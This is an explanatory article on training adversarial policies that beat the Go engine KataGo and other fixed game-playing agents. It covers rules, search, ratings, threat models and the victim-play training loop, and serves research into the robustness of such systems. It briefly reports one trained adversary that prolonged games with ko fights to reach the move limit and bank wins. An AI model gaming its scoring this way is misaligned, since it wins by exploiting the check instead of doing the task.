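# Training adversarial policies against search-based Go engines

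## Search-based Go engines and what counts as an attack on one

An adversarial policy is a game-playing agent trained to beat one particular opponent, called the victim, which stays fixed during training. The agent need not be good at anything else. Earlier work tried the idea on simulated robots, but since 2022 the best-known case has been the board game Go, in which the strongest programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings above human level, although they lose to human amateurs.

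### The game and how it ends

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid, which has 19 by 19 lines in the standard game. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. Stones do not move once placed, but when the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is removed from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move. These rules apply to groups of any size, and losing a group of forty stones usually decides the game.

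Eyes are separate empty spaces inside a group of stones. A group with two eyes can stay on the board permanently, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Stones that can neither escape nor make two eyes are dead, even while they are still on the board.

Some captures would let the players take and retake the same stone forever. The ko rule stops this by forbidding an immediate recapture that restores the previous position, so the player has to move elsewhere first. A stricter version, superko, forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. Black moves first, and White receives a few points, called komi, in compensation. Wang and colleagues used a komi of 6.5 throughout, and the half point rules out draws. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

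Human players then agree which stones are dead, remove them, and count. If they disagree, they play on until the matter is clear, or ask a referee. A program that plays millions of games against itself needs a rule that requires no judgement, and most researchers use the Tromp-Taylor rules. Each player scores one point for every stone of their own on the board, and one for every empty point from which paths along empty points lead only to their own stones.

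The difference matters most for dead stones. Suppose Black has walled off a ten-point corner with one dead white stone inside. Human players would remove the stone and give Black all ten points. Under plain Tromp-Taylor scoring, White gets a point for the stone, and nobody gets the nine empty points around it because they touch both colours. Black can avoid this by playing on and capturing the stone. The extra moves don't lower Black's score, because a black stone in Black's own territory scores the same as an empty point there, so passing before the capture is a mistake.

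Wang and colleagues used a slightly milder version. Before counting, the computer removes enemy stones from areas that are pass-alive, meaning that the groups around them would survive even if their owner passed on every turn. An algorithm can prove this without judgement. Dead stones in areas that are merely safe in practice still count. KataGo had already trained under these rules. It receives the rules as an input, and its training covered many rule sets, with this one appearing at least as often as any other. Its optional features for passing the way humans do were switched off.

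### How an AlphaZero-type engine picks a move

Strong Go engines follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned its games without human examples. They use one neural network that takes a position as input and produces two outputs used in play. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. KataGo's network has other heads, such as one that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, but these only speed up training.

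The training data come from self-play, in which the engine plays against itself and searches before each move. The network's policy head then learns to imitate the moves that the search favoured, and its value head learns to predict who won each game. A better network improves the next round of searches, which gives the policy head better moves to imitate.

The engine searches with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which starts from the current position and grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step, called a visit, follows moves down the tree from the current position. At each position, the algorithm prefers moves that have led to good value estimates and moves to which the policy head gives a high probability, and it gives less preference to moves it has already tried often. It chooses the opponent's moves the same way, from the opponent's side, *using the engine's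 own network to predict the replies*. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the algorithm includes the result in the average value of every position along the path. After the last visit, the engine chooses its move mainly by visit count, favoring moves with more visits. Without search, it plays straight from the policy head.

Search can therefore correct the network, but only on the moves it explores. If the policy head gives the right move a tiny probability, a short search may never try it. More visits help but take more time. Ten million visits per move, the most that Wang and colleagues gave their victim, take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

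### KataGo, and how strong Latest was

KataGo is an open-source engine that David Wu published in 2019. Volunteers have lent computing time to its public training run since November 2020. Wang and colleagues aimed their attacks mainly at one network from June 2022, with 40 blocks of layers and 256 channels. They named it Latest because it was the latest confidently rated network at the time, according to their website *Adversarial policies in Go*. Lightvector (Wu's user name) and ez4u discussed what "confidently rated" means on KataGo's training site in the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*. To find its strongest confidently rated network, the site drops those whose rating has a standard deviation of 100 points or more, then takes the one with the highest mean minus two standard deviations, so a new network cannot rank first because of a handful of lucky wins.

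How strong is that in human terms? The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every one lost. Wang and colleagues reached their estimate through a chain of other engines:

- The best human on goratings.org, a rating site for professionals, stood at 3845 in 2022. ELF OpenGo, an older engine, had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals at 80,000 visits a move. They assumed that it would beat the best human at least nine times in ten, which gives it 4245 or more.
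- ELF's final version was about 150 points stronger, so 4395. The best network of the original KataGo paper was slightly stronger than that version at 1600 visits, and they carried the same 4395 over to it at 80,000 visits.
- Latest without search won 27 of 3200 games against that older KataGo network at 1600 visits, a gap of about 823 points. Going from 1600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 more to the older network.

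Subtracting both gaps from 4395 puts Latest without search at about 2738, the level of a weak professional. This estimate is uncertain. At 95% confidence, a 20–0 record supports a win rate above 83% but is not enough to establish one above 90%. The estimate also depends on rating gaps carrying over from one pair of engines to the next, which they do not do for the adversaries.

A second estimate came from KGS, a public Go server. Three bots running a very slightly weaker network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th there, among humans whose European rankings ranged from 6 to 78. This suggests that the network without search plays at the level of a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues were wary of this estimate because people play less seriously online, some cheat with engines, and a human can play the same bot repeatedly until they find a weakness. Still, the two methods gave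 similar estimates, and neither is high enough to support the phrase "competitive with top professionals", which their main text also uses for the network without search.

Search quickly makes a difference. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives similar estimates for later KataGo networks, starting from the same figure of 2738.

| Network | Visits per move | Estimated rating | Source |
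|---|---|---|---|
| Latest (June 2022) | no search | 2738 | Wang and colleagues |
| Latest | 8 | 3063 | Wang and colleagues |
| Latest | 512 | 4500 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 64 | 3951 | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 64 | 3967 | Tseng and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues call Latest superhuman beyond 128 visits. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold at 64 visits for the December 2023 network, because its rating at that setting, 3951, is higher than 3877, the highest any human had reached on the site by May 2024. The 74-point margin corresponds to winning about six games in ten, and the uncertainty in the starting figure could easily exceed it, so the exact threshold deserves little weight. This uncertainty matters less for the main experiments, which gave the victims 512, 4096 or more visits.

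KataGo's training run has since moved to newer networks. It switched to a new 18-block design in 2023 and added a larger 28-block one in May 2024. In March and April 2026 it added two strong networks from outside contributors, the second of which also began to supply self-play games. All of these are convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. On 25 August 2026, KataGo's developers announced the run's first transformers, which relate distant parts of the board directly. In autumn 2026 the training site listed kata1-tf3-b11c768-s12382M-d6533M as both its newest and its strongest confidently rated network ("tf" presumably stands for transformer). The developers suspect that training problems are still holding the transformers back.

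Neither main paper attacked the 28-block networks or any of those from 2026. The latest network that Wang and colleagues attacked was a 60-block network from May 2023. Tseng and colleagues beat two of the 18-block networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, and also trained and beat a transformer of their own. The win rates in both papers apply only to the networks tested. The site's ratings don't show how well the other networks would resist an attack, since they come from games among KataGo networks, not against an opponent trained to beat one of them.

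### What the attacker may do

In the threat model of Wang and colleagues, which Tseng and colleagues adopted, the attacker is one of the two players. Like any player, it can place a stone or pass, and it has to win under the rules. It also has gray-box access to the victim, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position and read the outputs but cannot see the weights or compute gradients through them.

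Anyone can download KataGo's weights, so this limit is self-imposed. It keeps the method usable against commercial programs that an attacker can run but not inspect. It also rules out an attack that Tseng and colleagues point out: with the weights, an attacker could play a copy of the victim against it and win half the games without training anything.

The victim's weights are fixed, so it does not learn from its losses. A trick that beats it will keep working, and the adversary can practice it over many thousands of games. People mostly use trained engines this way, with the same weights they downloaded. A fixed victim also gives the attacker a real advantage, and attacking one that kept learning would be a different problem.

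Such an engine must have weak spots, because Go has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions and nobody can play it perfectly. It was uncertain whether anyone could find them by playing, since self-play should already have exposed and corrected the easy ones.

### Adding stones to the board instead

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, published the same year, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe a different kind of attack. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, trying to make the engine commit an error that even a weak player could recognise.

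They used KataGo at 800 visits as an examiner to define "no difference". The examiner's estimate of the winning chances had to change by no more than ten percentage points, and each added stone had to be worth no more than a pass. An attack counted only if the engine under test handled the original position properly but made a large error on the altered one. In the main test with search, the error had to be at least 50 percentage points, either in the engine's estimate of its own chances (a value attack) or in the worth of the move it chose (a policy attack).

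Without search, KataGo's network was misled by two added stones in each of 19 self-play games by AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. At 50 visits, the value attack still worked in 11 games (58%) and the policy attack in 13 (68%). (The abstract gives 58% for losing moves, but the results table gives it for value attacks.) In a sample of 100 examples, amateur players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90%. They could confirm all the bad moves made by engines without search, but only 70% of those made by engines with search, which were subtler.

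The engine's reliance on the most recent move was part of the cause. When Lan and colleagues averaged the policy head's outputs for the same position under the original and a reordered move history, the success rate of one-stone policy attacks on the bare network fell from 84% to 58%.

Wang and colleagues object that these inputs are unrealistic. The network sees the game's history, which now includes a strange move that the engine supposedly chose. This is true even when only one stone is added, because the other side's turn then appears as a pass. An attacker who could choose the victim's moves could also simply make it resign. The objection is right about what counts as an attack during a game, but it does not undo the finding that an irrelevant stone can make a strong engine's judgement collapse. Lan and colleagues themselves note that they lack a way to steer the engine into such positions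 by playing against it.

Lan and colleagues also objected that the early adversary of Wang and colleagues won on points because dead stones remained on the board when the game ended, and that it still lost to KataGo under a realistic count. By human custom they are right. The reply is that KataGo had trained on the rules it lost under and was set to follow them, so its pass was still an error. The objection does not apply to the later adversary, which wins by capturing a large group.

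### Why winning is not enough

Suppose someone trains KataGo for another year, and the new version beats a fixed copy of the old one nine times in ten using only legal moves. They have built a stronger player but haven't found a particular flaw in the old version. Beating the victim by letting the adversary search far longer wouldn't reveal one either.

For this reason, Wang and colleagues judge an attack by both its win rate and the computing power it needs in training and during play. Tseng and colleagues measure a victim's robustness by the least training compute that produces an adversary with a given win rate, provided the adversary uses no more compute per move than the victim. For a 50% win rate, this minimum is trivially at most the compute used to train the victim, since repeating that training would produce an equal opponent. An attack becomes interesting when it wins much more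 often than that with a small fraction of the victim's training compute. Nobody can compute the true minimum, because that would mean trying every possible way to train an adversary. Each successful attack only shows that the minimum is no higher than the compute the attacker used.

Beating the victim after training with little compute is not enough to count as an attack either. A much more efficient training method might one day produce a Go player stronger than KataGo with little compute, and Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack. They therefore also look for an adversary that loses to players the victim would beat, because general skill would not easily explain such an adversary's wins over the victim. Tseng and colleagues also ask whether a person of ordinary skill, playing in the victim's place at the critical moment, could reliably have done better. An amateur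 almost always could against the attacks in their paper.

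## Learning to beat one fixed opponent: earlier methods

The attacks on KataGo grew out of earlier attempts to find the strategy that does best against a particular strong player, which game theorists call a best response. Poker researchers were working on this problem by 2011. Tournaments between their programs showed which one was better, but didn't measure each program's exploitability, meaning how badly it would do against a best response.

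### Best response and exploitability

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to every possible move in every position. Write V for the victim's policy, A for its opponent's, and u(A, V) for the opponent's average payoff, counting 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A best response to V is a policy whose payoff against V no other policy can exceed:

BR(V) = { A : u(A, V) = max<sub>A′</sub> u(A′, V) }

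The best response to one fixed opponent can be a poor policy against everyone else. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper, which loses every game to someone who always plays scissors.

Exploitability compares the best response's payoff with G, the value of the game, which is what perfect play by both sides would give. With B standing for any policy of the other player:

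G = max<sub>A</sub> min<sub>B</sub> u(A, B)

exploitability(V) = max<sub>A</sub> u(A, V) − G

In Go, G depends on who moves first and on komi. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) averages over both seats, so one seat's advantage cancels the other's disadvantage and G drops out. Without draws, an opponent that wins a share p of its games earns 2p − 1 on average. Exploitability then ranges from 0 for a perfect player to 1 for a victim that some opponent always beats.

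Computing the maximum exactly can require searching the whole game tree. Poker researchers computed it for a variant with about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, but Go's game tree is far too large. The alternative is to train an adversary Â and measure u(Â, V). Since Â is one of the policies the maximum is taken over, u(Â, V) is a lower bound on exploitability.

An adversary that wins 90% of its games shows that the victim's exploitability is at least 0.8, subject to sampling error. One that wins 40% gives a lower bound of −0.2, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative. The victim may be robust or the training may have been poor, and the win rate alone is not enough to tell which.

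### Turning two players into one

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out the threat model that Wang and colleagues later took over, and with it a way to simplify the problem. Write T(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the adversary does a and the victim does b. If V never changes, the victim's choice of b is just another source of chance. Averaging over it leaves a game with one player:

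T<sub>V</sub>(s′ | s, a) = Σ<sub>b</sub> V(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The adversary's reward incorporates the victim's action in the same way. Go is simpler because the players alternate and the rules involve no chance. After the adversary places a stone, the probability of each next position is the probability that the victim plays the move leading to it. The state has to include everything the victim's choice depends on, which for KataGo means the recent moves as well as the stones on the board.

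This kind of one-player problem is a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An optimal policy for this process is a best response to V. If the victim kept learning, T<sub>V</sub> would change during training.

An attacker who knows the rules of Go still does not know T<sub>V</sub>, because it also depends on V. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversary access only to the victim's sampled actions, so it had to learn entirely from games it had played. An attacker who can query the victim's move probabilities can also predict its replies and look ahead. Much of the difference between the methods below comes from how they use this access.

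### Local best response in poker

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players hold two private cards each and bet over four rounds while five public cards appear. A player can fold, call, or raise by almost any amount, which gives over 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, describe a cheap way to find a lower bound on exploitability in this game. Their algorithm, local best response, needs no training. It works out each action as it plays:

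1. It keeps a probability for each of the 1326 hands the opponent might hold. After every action by the opponent, it multiplies each probability by how likely the opponent's policy was to act that way with that hand, then rescales them to sum to one. Because it can query the policy, these probabilities are exact.
2. On its own turn, it assumes that nobody will bet again after its next action. It deals out every possible set of remaining public cards and computes w, its chance of winning when the players show their hands.
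3. If calling costs c, a call is worth w × pot − (1 − w) × c.
4. For a raise of r, it first computes f, the probability that the opponent folds. The raise is worth f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + r) − (1 − w′) × (c + r)], where w′ is the chance of winning against the hands that would not fold.
5. It takes the action with the highest value, and folds if no value is above zero.

Lisý and Bowling ran local best response against four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, two of which had finished second and third in 2016. In that year's matches among the top three, no program won by more than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h; the big blind is the larger of two forced opening bets). Against local best response, every program lost more than 3180 mBB/h, at 97.5% confidence, while a player who folds every hand loses 750. Act1 was the least exploitable program but had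 lost its competition match to Slumbot, so the ranking by results differed from the ranking by robustness.

The bound depends heavily on the algorithm's settings. With 56 bet sizes available from the start, the algorithm won 763 mBB/h from Slumbot. When Lisý and Bowling forced it to check or call through the first two rounds, it won 3763. The algorithm is greedy and bets big before the later cards reveal information it could exploit.

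Local best response can also miss a weakness altogether. One program kept full information about the cards but considered only four betting actions. Within those four actions, a full best response would win 90 mBB/h against it, but local best response lost 536 mBB/h. With more bet sizes available, local best response won 2403 mBB/h against the same program.

Wang and colleagues note that the method relies on poker heuristics that do not apply to Go. In poker, assuming that betting stops gives a sensible estimate, because the players can show their cards at any point and somebody wins the pot. If Go players stopped in the middle of a game, the score would be a poor guide to who had been winning. Go also has no hidden cards to track, since both players see the whole board. Looking one action ahead would be very unlikely to find a plan that takes dozens of moves to work. An attack on Go needs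 a learned value function that estimates how good each position is against the particular victim.

### Simulated humanoids

Gleave and colleagues used neither a starting heuristic nor search. They took agents that other researchers had trained by self-play in four zero-sum games between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. The other two games are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants".

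The victims had trained for 680 to 1360 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. It used proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no model of the environment. The only reward came at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or tie.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games as the blocker, while a normal blocker won 47%. It never stood up but fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary in Kick and Defend also never stood up. In humanoid sumo, where falling means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than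 ordinary trained opponents did.

To test whether the adversary was physically blocking the runner, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of the adversary's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game, and changed nothing else. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversary. Against a normal blocker, blinding hurt the runner, as expected, and the blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%. This is strong evidence that the adversary won through what the runner saw. It also means that whether the sighted or the blinded runner is stronger depends on the opponent.

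To test whether any strange behaviour would confuse the victims, Gleave and colleagues tried opponents that moved at random or not at all. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, but 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend. So in most of the games, the adversary was exploiting a more specific weakness than unfamiliarity. Its behaviour still pushed activity in the victim's network far from the normal pattern, usually further than random movement did.

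Gleave and colleagues also suggest that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. Adversaries did much worse in ant sumo, where the victim observes 15 numbers describing the adversary's joint positions, than in humanoid sumo, where it observes 24. This is weak evidence, because a four-legged body is also harder to topple.

Fine-tuning the You Shall Not Pass victim against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%. Training against the adversary alone made the victim forget how to play normal opponents. Mixing in normal games reduced this problem, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before fine-tuning. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the fine-tuned victims, the new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had. They used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

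Later work gave the adversary more knowledge of its victim. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, recorded the victim's play and trained an imitator on it to help the adversary. They report significantly higher rates of wins and ties than earlier attacks. An imitator is useful when the attacker cannot query the victim's probabilities, as it can with KataGo.

### Approximate best response

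Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, developed information set Monte Carlo tree search best response (ISMCTS-BR), which combines the exact knowledge of the opponent used in local best response with a learned value function. An information set is the group of situations that a player cannot tell apart, such as all the hands an opponent might hold. The team first posted the work in April 2020 and last revised it in November 2022.

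The learner has its own network and searches with it as AlphaZero does, except at two points in each simulation (another word for a visit):

1. At the start, the algorithm samples the hidden information from its exact probabilities given the opponent's policy, which local best response also computes. In Go nothing is hidden, so it simply starts from the current position.
2. At the opponent's turns in the search tree, it takes an action from *the opponent's policy* instead of predicting the reply with the learner's own network.

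Training then adjusts the network on the games the learner has played. For a position with visit shares π and final result z, where the network gave policy p and value v, the loss is

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

This is AlphaZero's loss. The first two terms train the value and the policy as in self-play, and the last keeps the network's weights θ small. But every result z now comes from a game against the fixed opponent. The value output therefore learns to estimate how good a position is against that opponent, even if the position would be lost against a perfect player.

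In the Go experiments, the learner's search modeled the opponent using only its policy head. The opponent searched with 800 simulations per move when it played, so the learner planned against a weaker version of the player it faced. This can lower the learner's win rate, but it does not invalidate the result. The learner still plays legal moves against the real opponent, so its win rate is a lower bound on how often the opponent can be beaten. Timbers and colleagues point out that an attacker could even substitute a learned imitation of the opponent, or estimate the opponent's move probabilities by querying it repeatedly.

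Hidden information limits the method. As *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, computing the exact probabilities requires listing every history consistent with what the player knows and calculating how likely the opponent was to reach each one. This takes too much computation when the list is long. Go is unaffected because it has no hidden information, so the list has only one entry.

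#### Checks against known answers

In small games, Timbers and colleagues could compute the true best response and measure how close the learner came to it. They used Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and small maps of Scotland Yard, a board game in which players chase a hidden fugitive. The learner faced an opponent that moved at random and one trained with CFR+, an algorithm that gradually approaches perfect play. They stopped CFR+ after ten rounds, so the second opponent still had weaknesses, though less obvious ones than the random player's.

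| Game | Share of the exact answer, random opponent | Share of the exact answer, CFR+ opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97% | 99.9% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95% | 95.7% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97% | 99.5% |
| Scotland Yard, "Glasses" | 99% | 94.9% |
| Scotland Yard, "War Museum" | 96% | 99.9% |
| Scotland Yard, "Queen Mary's Garden" | 98% | 99.6% |
| Scotland Yard, "Kennington Double" | 99% | 97.6% |

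In limit hold'em, which is much larger, the exact figure for a random opponent is 8800 mBB/h, summed over both seats. The learner reached 7960 and local best response reached 5690. For an opponent that always calls, the exact figure is 2330, and local best response did slightly better than the learner, with 2310 against 2270. Local best response assumes that nobody bets again, which is correct for that opponent.

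These checks show that the algorithm works, but not that its bounds are tight against strong players in large games, and the Slumbot result suggests they may not be. The learner won 1259 mBB/h from a reconstruction of the 2016 program. Local best response had won only 522 and 763 from the original when free to act in every round, but it won 4020 once Lisý and Bowling restricted its early betting by hand. If the reconstruction was faithful, the learner won less than a third of what local best response had already shown was possible.

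Training curves also show how much training an attacker needs, which can differ between two policies that are about equally exploitable in theory. In Leduc poker, a tiny poker variant, a policy from seven iterations of CFR+ has an exploitability of 1.01, and a policy that always folds has an exploitability of 1. The learner took longer to exploit the CFR+ policy.

#### The result in Go

Timbers and colleagues trained two victims in the style of AlphaZero. One learned to predict the final result of each game, as AlphaZero did, and the other learned from its own value estimates 25 steps later. The first was the weaker player, winning only 23.25% of games against the second, but it was harder to exploit. At 800 simulations per move, the learner won roughly 20% of games against the first victim and 40% against the second.

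Neither figure is a useful lower bound on exploitability, because a best response would win at least half of its games. This training was less successful against the weaker victim, but that cannot establish that the weaker victim was more robust.

Timbers and colleagues got better results when they started with an easier opponent. They first trained the learner against AlphaZero with a single simulation per move, which amounts to no search. They then continued training the same network against AlphaZero with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 simulations. The victim's mistakes are easier to find when no search corrects its policy head, and the learner carries what it has found into the next stage. The opponent simulated in the learner's search is also closer to the actual opponent, at least in the early stages.

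The paper's text gives the outcome as "around 90%" but doesn't give the victim's search budget. Wang and colleagues read its graph as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. The formula above converts these to lower bounds of 0.8 and 0.3. Wang and colleagues estimate that the victim at 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional, and may be superhuman.

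### What the KataGo attack took over and what it changed

Wang and colleagues describe their method as a hybrid of the attack by Gleave and colleagues and AlphaZero-style training. Its mechanics are closest to those of ISMCTS-BR, which they treat as concurrent work.

| | Gleave and colleagues | Timbers and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Simulated robots | Private replica of AlphaZero | KataGo, which anyone can download |
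| Access to the victim | Sampled actions | Its policy | Its network's outputs |
| Adversary's search | None | Tree search with the victim's policy head | Tree search with the victim's policy head, or a full simulation of the victim |
| Curriculum | None | More victim search | Later victim checkpoints, then more victim search |
| Attack on a hardened victim | Yes, after fine-tuning | Not in the Go experiments | Yes, after a hard-coded patch and after adversarial training |
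| Example result | 86% in You Shall Not Pass | 65% at 800 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |

Comparing the win rates does not show which method is better, because the victims differ and nobody has run both Go attacks on the same victim. The 72% figure also comes from only 50 games. The KataGo result stands out because its victim, at 10 million visits, is far stronger than any human.

The choice of victim also affects what others can check. KataGo's developer and many Go players have reproduced the attacks on it, but outsiders cannot download the AlphaZero replica. The win rates that Timbers and colleagues report for Go also don't show whether their learner exploited a particular flaw or learned to play well, or whether it would have lost to players whom AlphaZero beats. Wang and colleagues did test their adversaries against human amateurs, and the amateurs won.

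## Victim-play: the training loop step by step

Wang and colleagues call their training method victim-play. The adversary plays whole games against a frozen victim, and its network learns only from positions where it was the adversary's turn to move. They built the method on KataGo's training code, so most of the loop works as it does in self-play.

### From the first move to the weight update

A single game passes through the loop like this:

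1. The program picks a board size and starts a game between the current adversary and the victim.
2. On its turn, the adversary searches with 600 visits, taking the victim's likely replies from the victim's own network. It then draws its move at random, with probabilities that rise with the visit counts, so it usually plays one of the most visited moves.
3. The victim replies with its own network and its own number of visits. In the early stages of training it plays straight from its policy head.
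4. Play continues until both sides pass in a row or until the rules can prove who owns every point. The program then scores the board under the modified Tromp-Taylor rules.
5. For each of the adversary's turns, the program stores one row of training data. The row holds the position, the share of visits that each move received, the result of the game, the final score and the final owner of every point. The program stores nothing for the victim's turns.
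6. The trainer draws batches of rows from recent games and adjusts the adversary's weights by gradient descent, which means changing each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the prediction error. The updated network then plays the next games.

| | KataGo's self-play | Victim-play |
|---|---|---|
| Players | The same network on both sides | The adversary and a frozen victim |
| Source of the opponent's replies during search | The player's own network | The victim's network |
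| Turns that become training data | Both sides' | The adversary's only |
| Meaning of a win | Beating an equal | Beating this victim |
| Who improves after the update | Both sides | The adversary only |

The victim's settings in step 3 include more than its number of visits, and if they differ from those used in evaluation, the adversary trains against a slightly different opponent from the one it has to beat. In normal play, for example, KataGo picks its final move using a cautious estimate of each move's value, but its training code switches this off because it slowed self-play. Tseng and colleagues found that leaving it off created a large gap in strength between training games and evaluation games, so they switched it on during training and brought several of the victim's other settings closer to those used in evaluation.

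Step 4 can also go wrong when games run very long, because KataGo's code ends them at a move limit and normally scores whatever is on the board. One adversary trained by Tseng and colleagues learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the limit, which happened in 59% of its games. They worried that it was collecting wins in positions it would have lost if play had continued. When they counted such games as losses for the adversary, the share of games reaching the limit fell to 22%. It fell to zero once they penalized stalling more than the heaviest normal defeat.

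### What the policy head and the value head learn

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's version of AlphaZero's loss. For one stored position, its main part is

L = −1.5 Σ<sub>r</sub> z(r) log ẑ(r) − Σ<sub>m</sub> π(m) log π̂(m) + c‖θ‖²

Here r is either a win or a loss for the player to move, z(r) is 1 for the actual result and 0 otherwise, and ẑ(r) is the value head's probability for r. The second sum is over the possible moves m, where π(m) is the share of search visits that went to m and π̂(m) is the policy head's probability for m. The last term again keeps the weights θ small.

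The second term trains the policy head to match the adversary's search, which in victim-play accounts for this victim's likely replies. A move that any decent player would punish can still collect many visits if the victim's network tends to answer it badly. The policy head then learns to assign that move a higher probability before any search, and later searches start from that probability.

The search must also try moves to which the policy head gives low probability. At the current position, KataGo's training search replaces a quarter of the policy head's probabilities with random noise. Once it has tried a move with noisy probability P, it gives that move at least √(2 × P × N) visits, where N is the number of visits so far. With P = 1% and N = 600, the minimum is about 3.5. Most of these moves turn out to be bad, so KataGo removes the extra visits before storing π, and the policy head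 does not learn to copy the noise.

The adversary's value head learns to predict the chance of beating this particular victim, as the learner of Timbers and colleagues does, whereas KataGo's value head learns to predict the chance of beating an equal opponent.

Wang and colleagues compared the predictions of Latest without search and the pass-adversary over 250 games. The pass-adversary, their first adversary, wins by getting the victim to pass too early. Near the end of these games, its value head predicted a 98.6% chance of winning on average, and it won 98.8% of them. After its last move, the victim had a predicted chance of winning above 99.5% in every game, according to its own value head. The mean squared error of the predicted score was 3.18 for the adversary and 49,742 for the victim. If these figures are in squared points, the typical errors were about 2 and 223 points.

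The adversary's network had trained on thousands of games like these, while KataGo had probably seen few or none in self-play. So the comparison shows that a much smaller network can learn to judge these positions almost perfectly, but not that the adversary judges Go positions better in general.

### Why the victim's moves stay out of the data

Wang and colleagues left the victim's turns out of the training data because they wanted the adversary "to exploit the victim, not mimic it". Storing those turns would double the number of rows per game, but their policy target would come from the victim, so the policy head would learn to play KataGo's moves. Even a perfect imitation, given the same amount of search, would win only half its games against the original.

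In self-play, unlike victim-play, every turn is a useful training example, because the same player takes both sides and the search improves on the policy head's initial move probabilities for each side.

The missing rows would also be of little use to the adversary, because its search takes the victim's replies from the victim's network and gives no weight to the adversary's value estimates for unfinished positions where the victim is to move.

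### Starting from random weights

Under the threat model, the attacker cannot start the adversary as a copy of the victim, so training starts from random weights. Wang and colleagues add that a random start encourages the adversary to explore and find weaknesses. A copy of KataGo would already favour good moves and might just become a slightly stronger Go player.

Another adversary started from an early KataGo network with the same 6-block design. It trained against patched Latest, which has a hard-coded rule against passing too early. The adversary learned to set up seki, a stand-off in which whichever side moves first loses stones. Patched Latest was not allowed to pass, so it had to move and lose them. The same adversary lost to Latest without the patch, so the exploit depended on the patch. Starting from a trained network didn't prevent the adversary from finding an exploit, but a single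 run is too little evidence to say which starting point is better.

The adversary's network starts with random weights, but its inputs contain some knowledge of Go. Like KataGo's network, it receives hand-made features along with the stones. These features mark groups with one, two or three liberties, areas that are provably safe, and stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, which is a forced chain of ataris. The adversary still has to learn how to use them.

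At first, the adversary loses almost every game. To see why that makes learning difficult, consider how the search picks which move to try next. KataGo chooses the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average value found after the move, P(c) is the policy head's probability for it, N(c) is its number of visits, and N is the total for all moves. An adversary that loses every game has a value head that predicts a loss everywhere, so V(c) is about the same for every move. Wu points out that the visits are then roughly proportional to P. The search hands the policy head's own opinion back to it as the training target, and the policy head has nothing to learn.

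### How lost games still teach something

The targets for KataGo's extra outputs vary even when the result does not. For the output that predicts who will own each point, the loss on a board of width b is

−(1.5 / b²) Σ<sub>l</sub> Σ<sub>p</sub> o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

where o(l, p) is 1 if player p ends up owning point l, 0 if the other player does, and 0.5 if neither does, and ô(l, p) is the prediction. Dividing by b², the number of points on the board, turns the sum into an average. Since its factor is also 1.5, the average error per point counts as much as the error on the result of the game.

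Suppose the adversary loses by 200 points but keeps a small group alive in one corner. The game result records only the loss. The ownership target also shows that the corner stones survived and the rest did not, which helps the network learn what makes a group safe. The ownership output shares most of the network's layers with the policy and value heads, so they can also use the features learned from this target.

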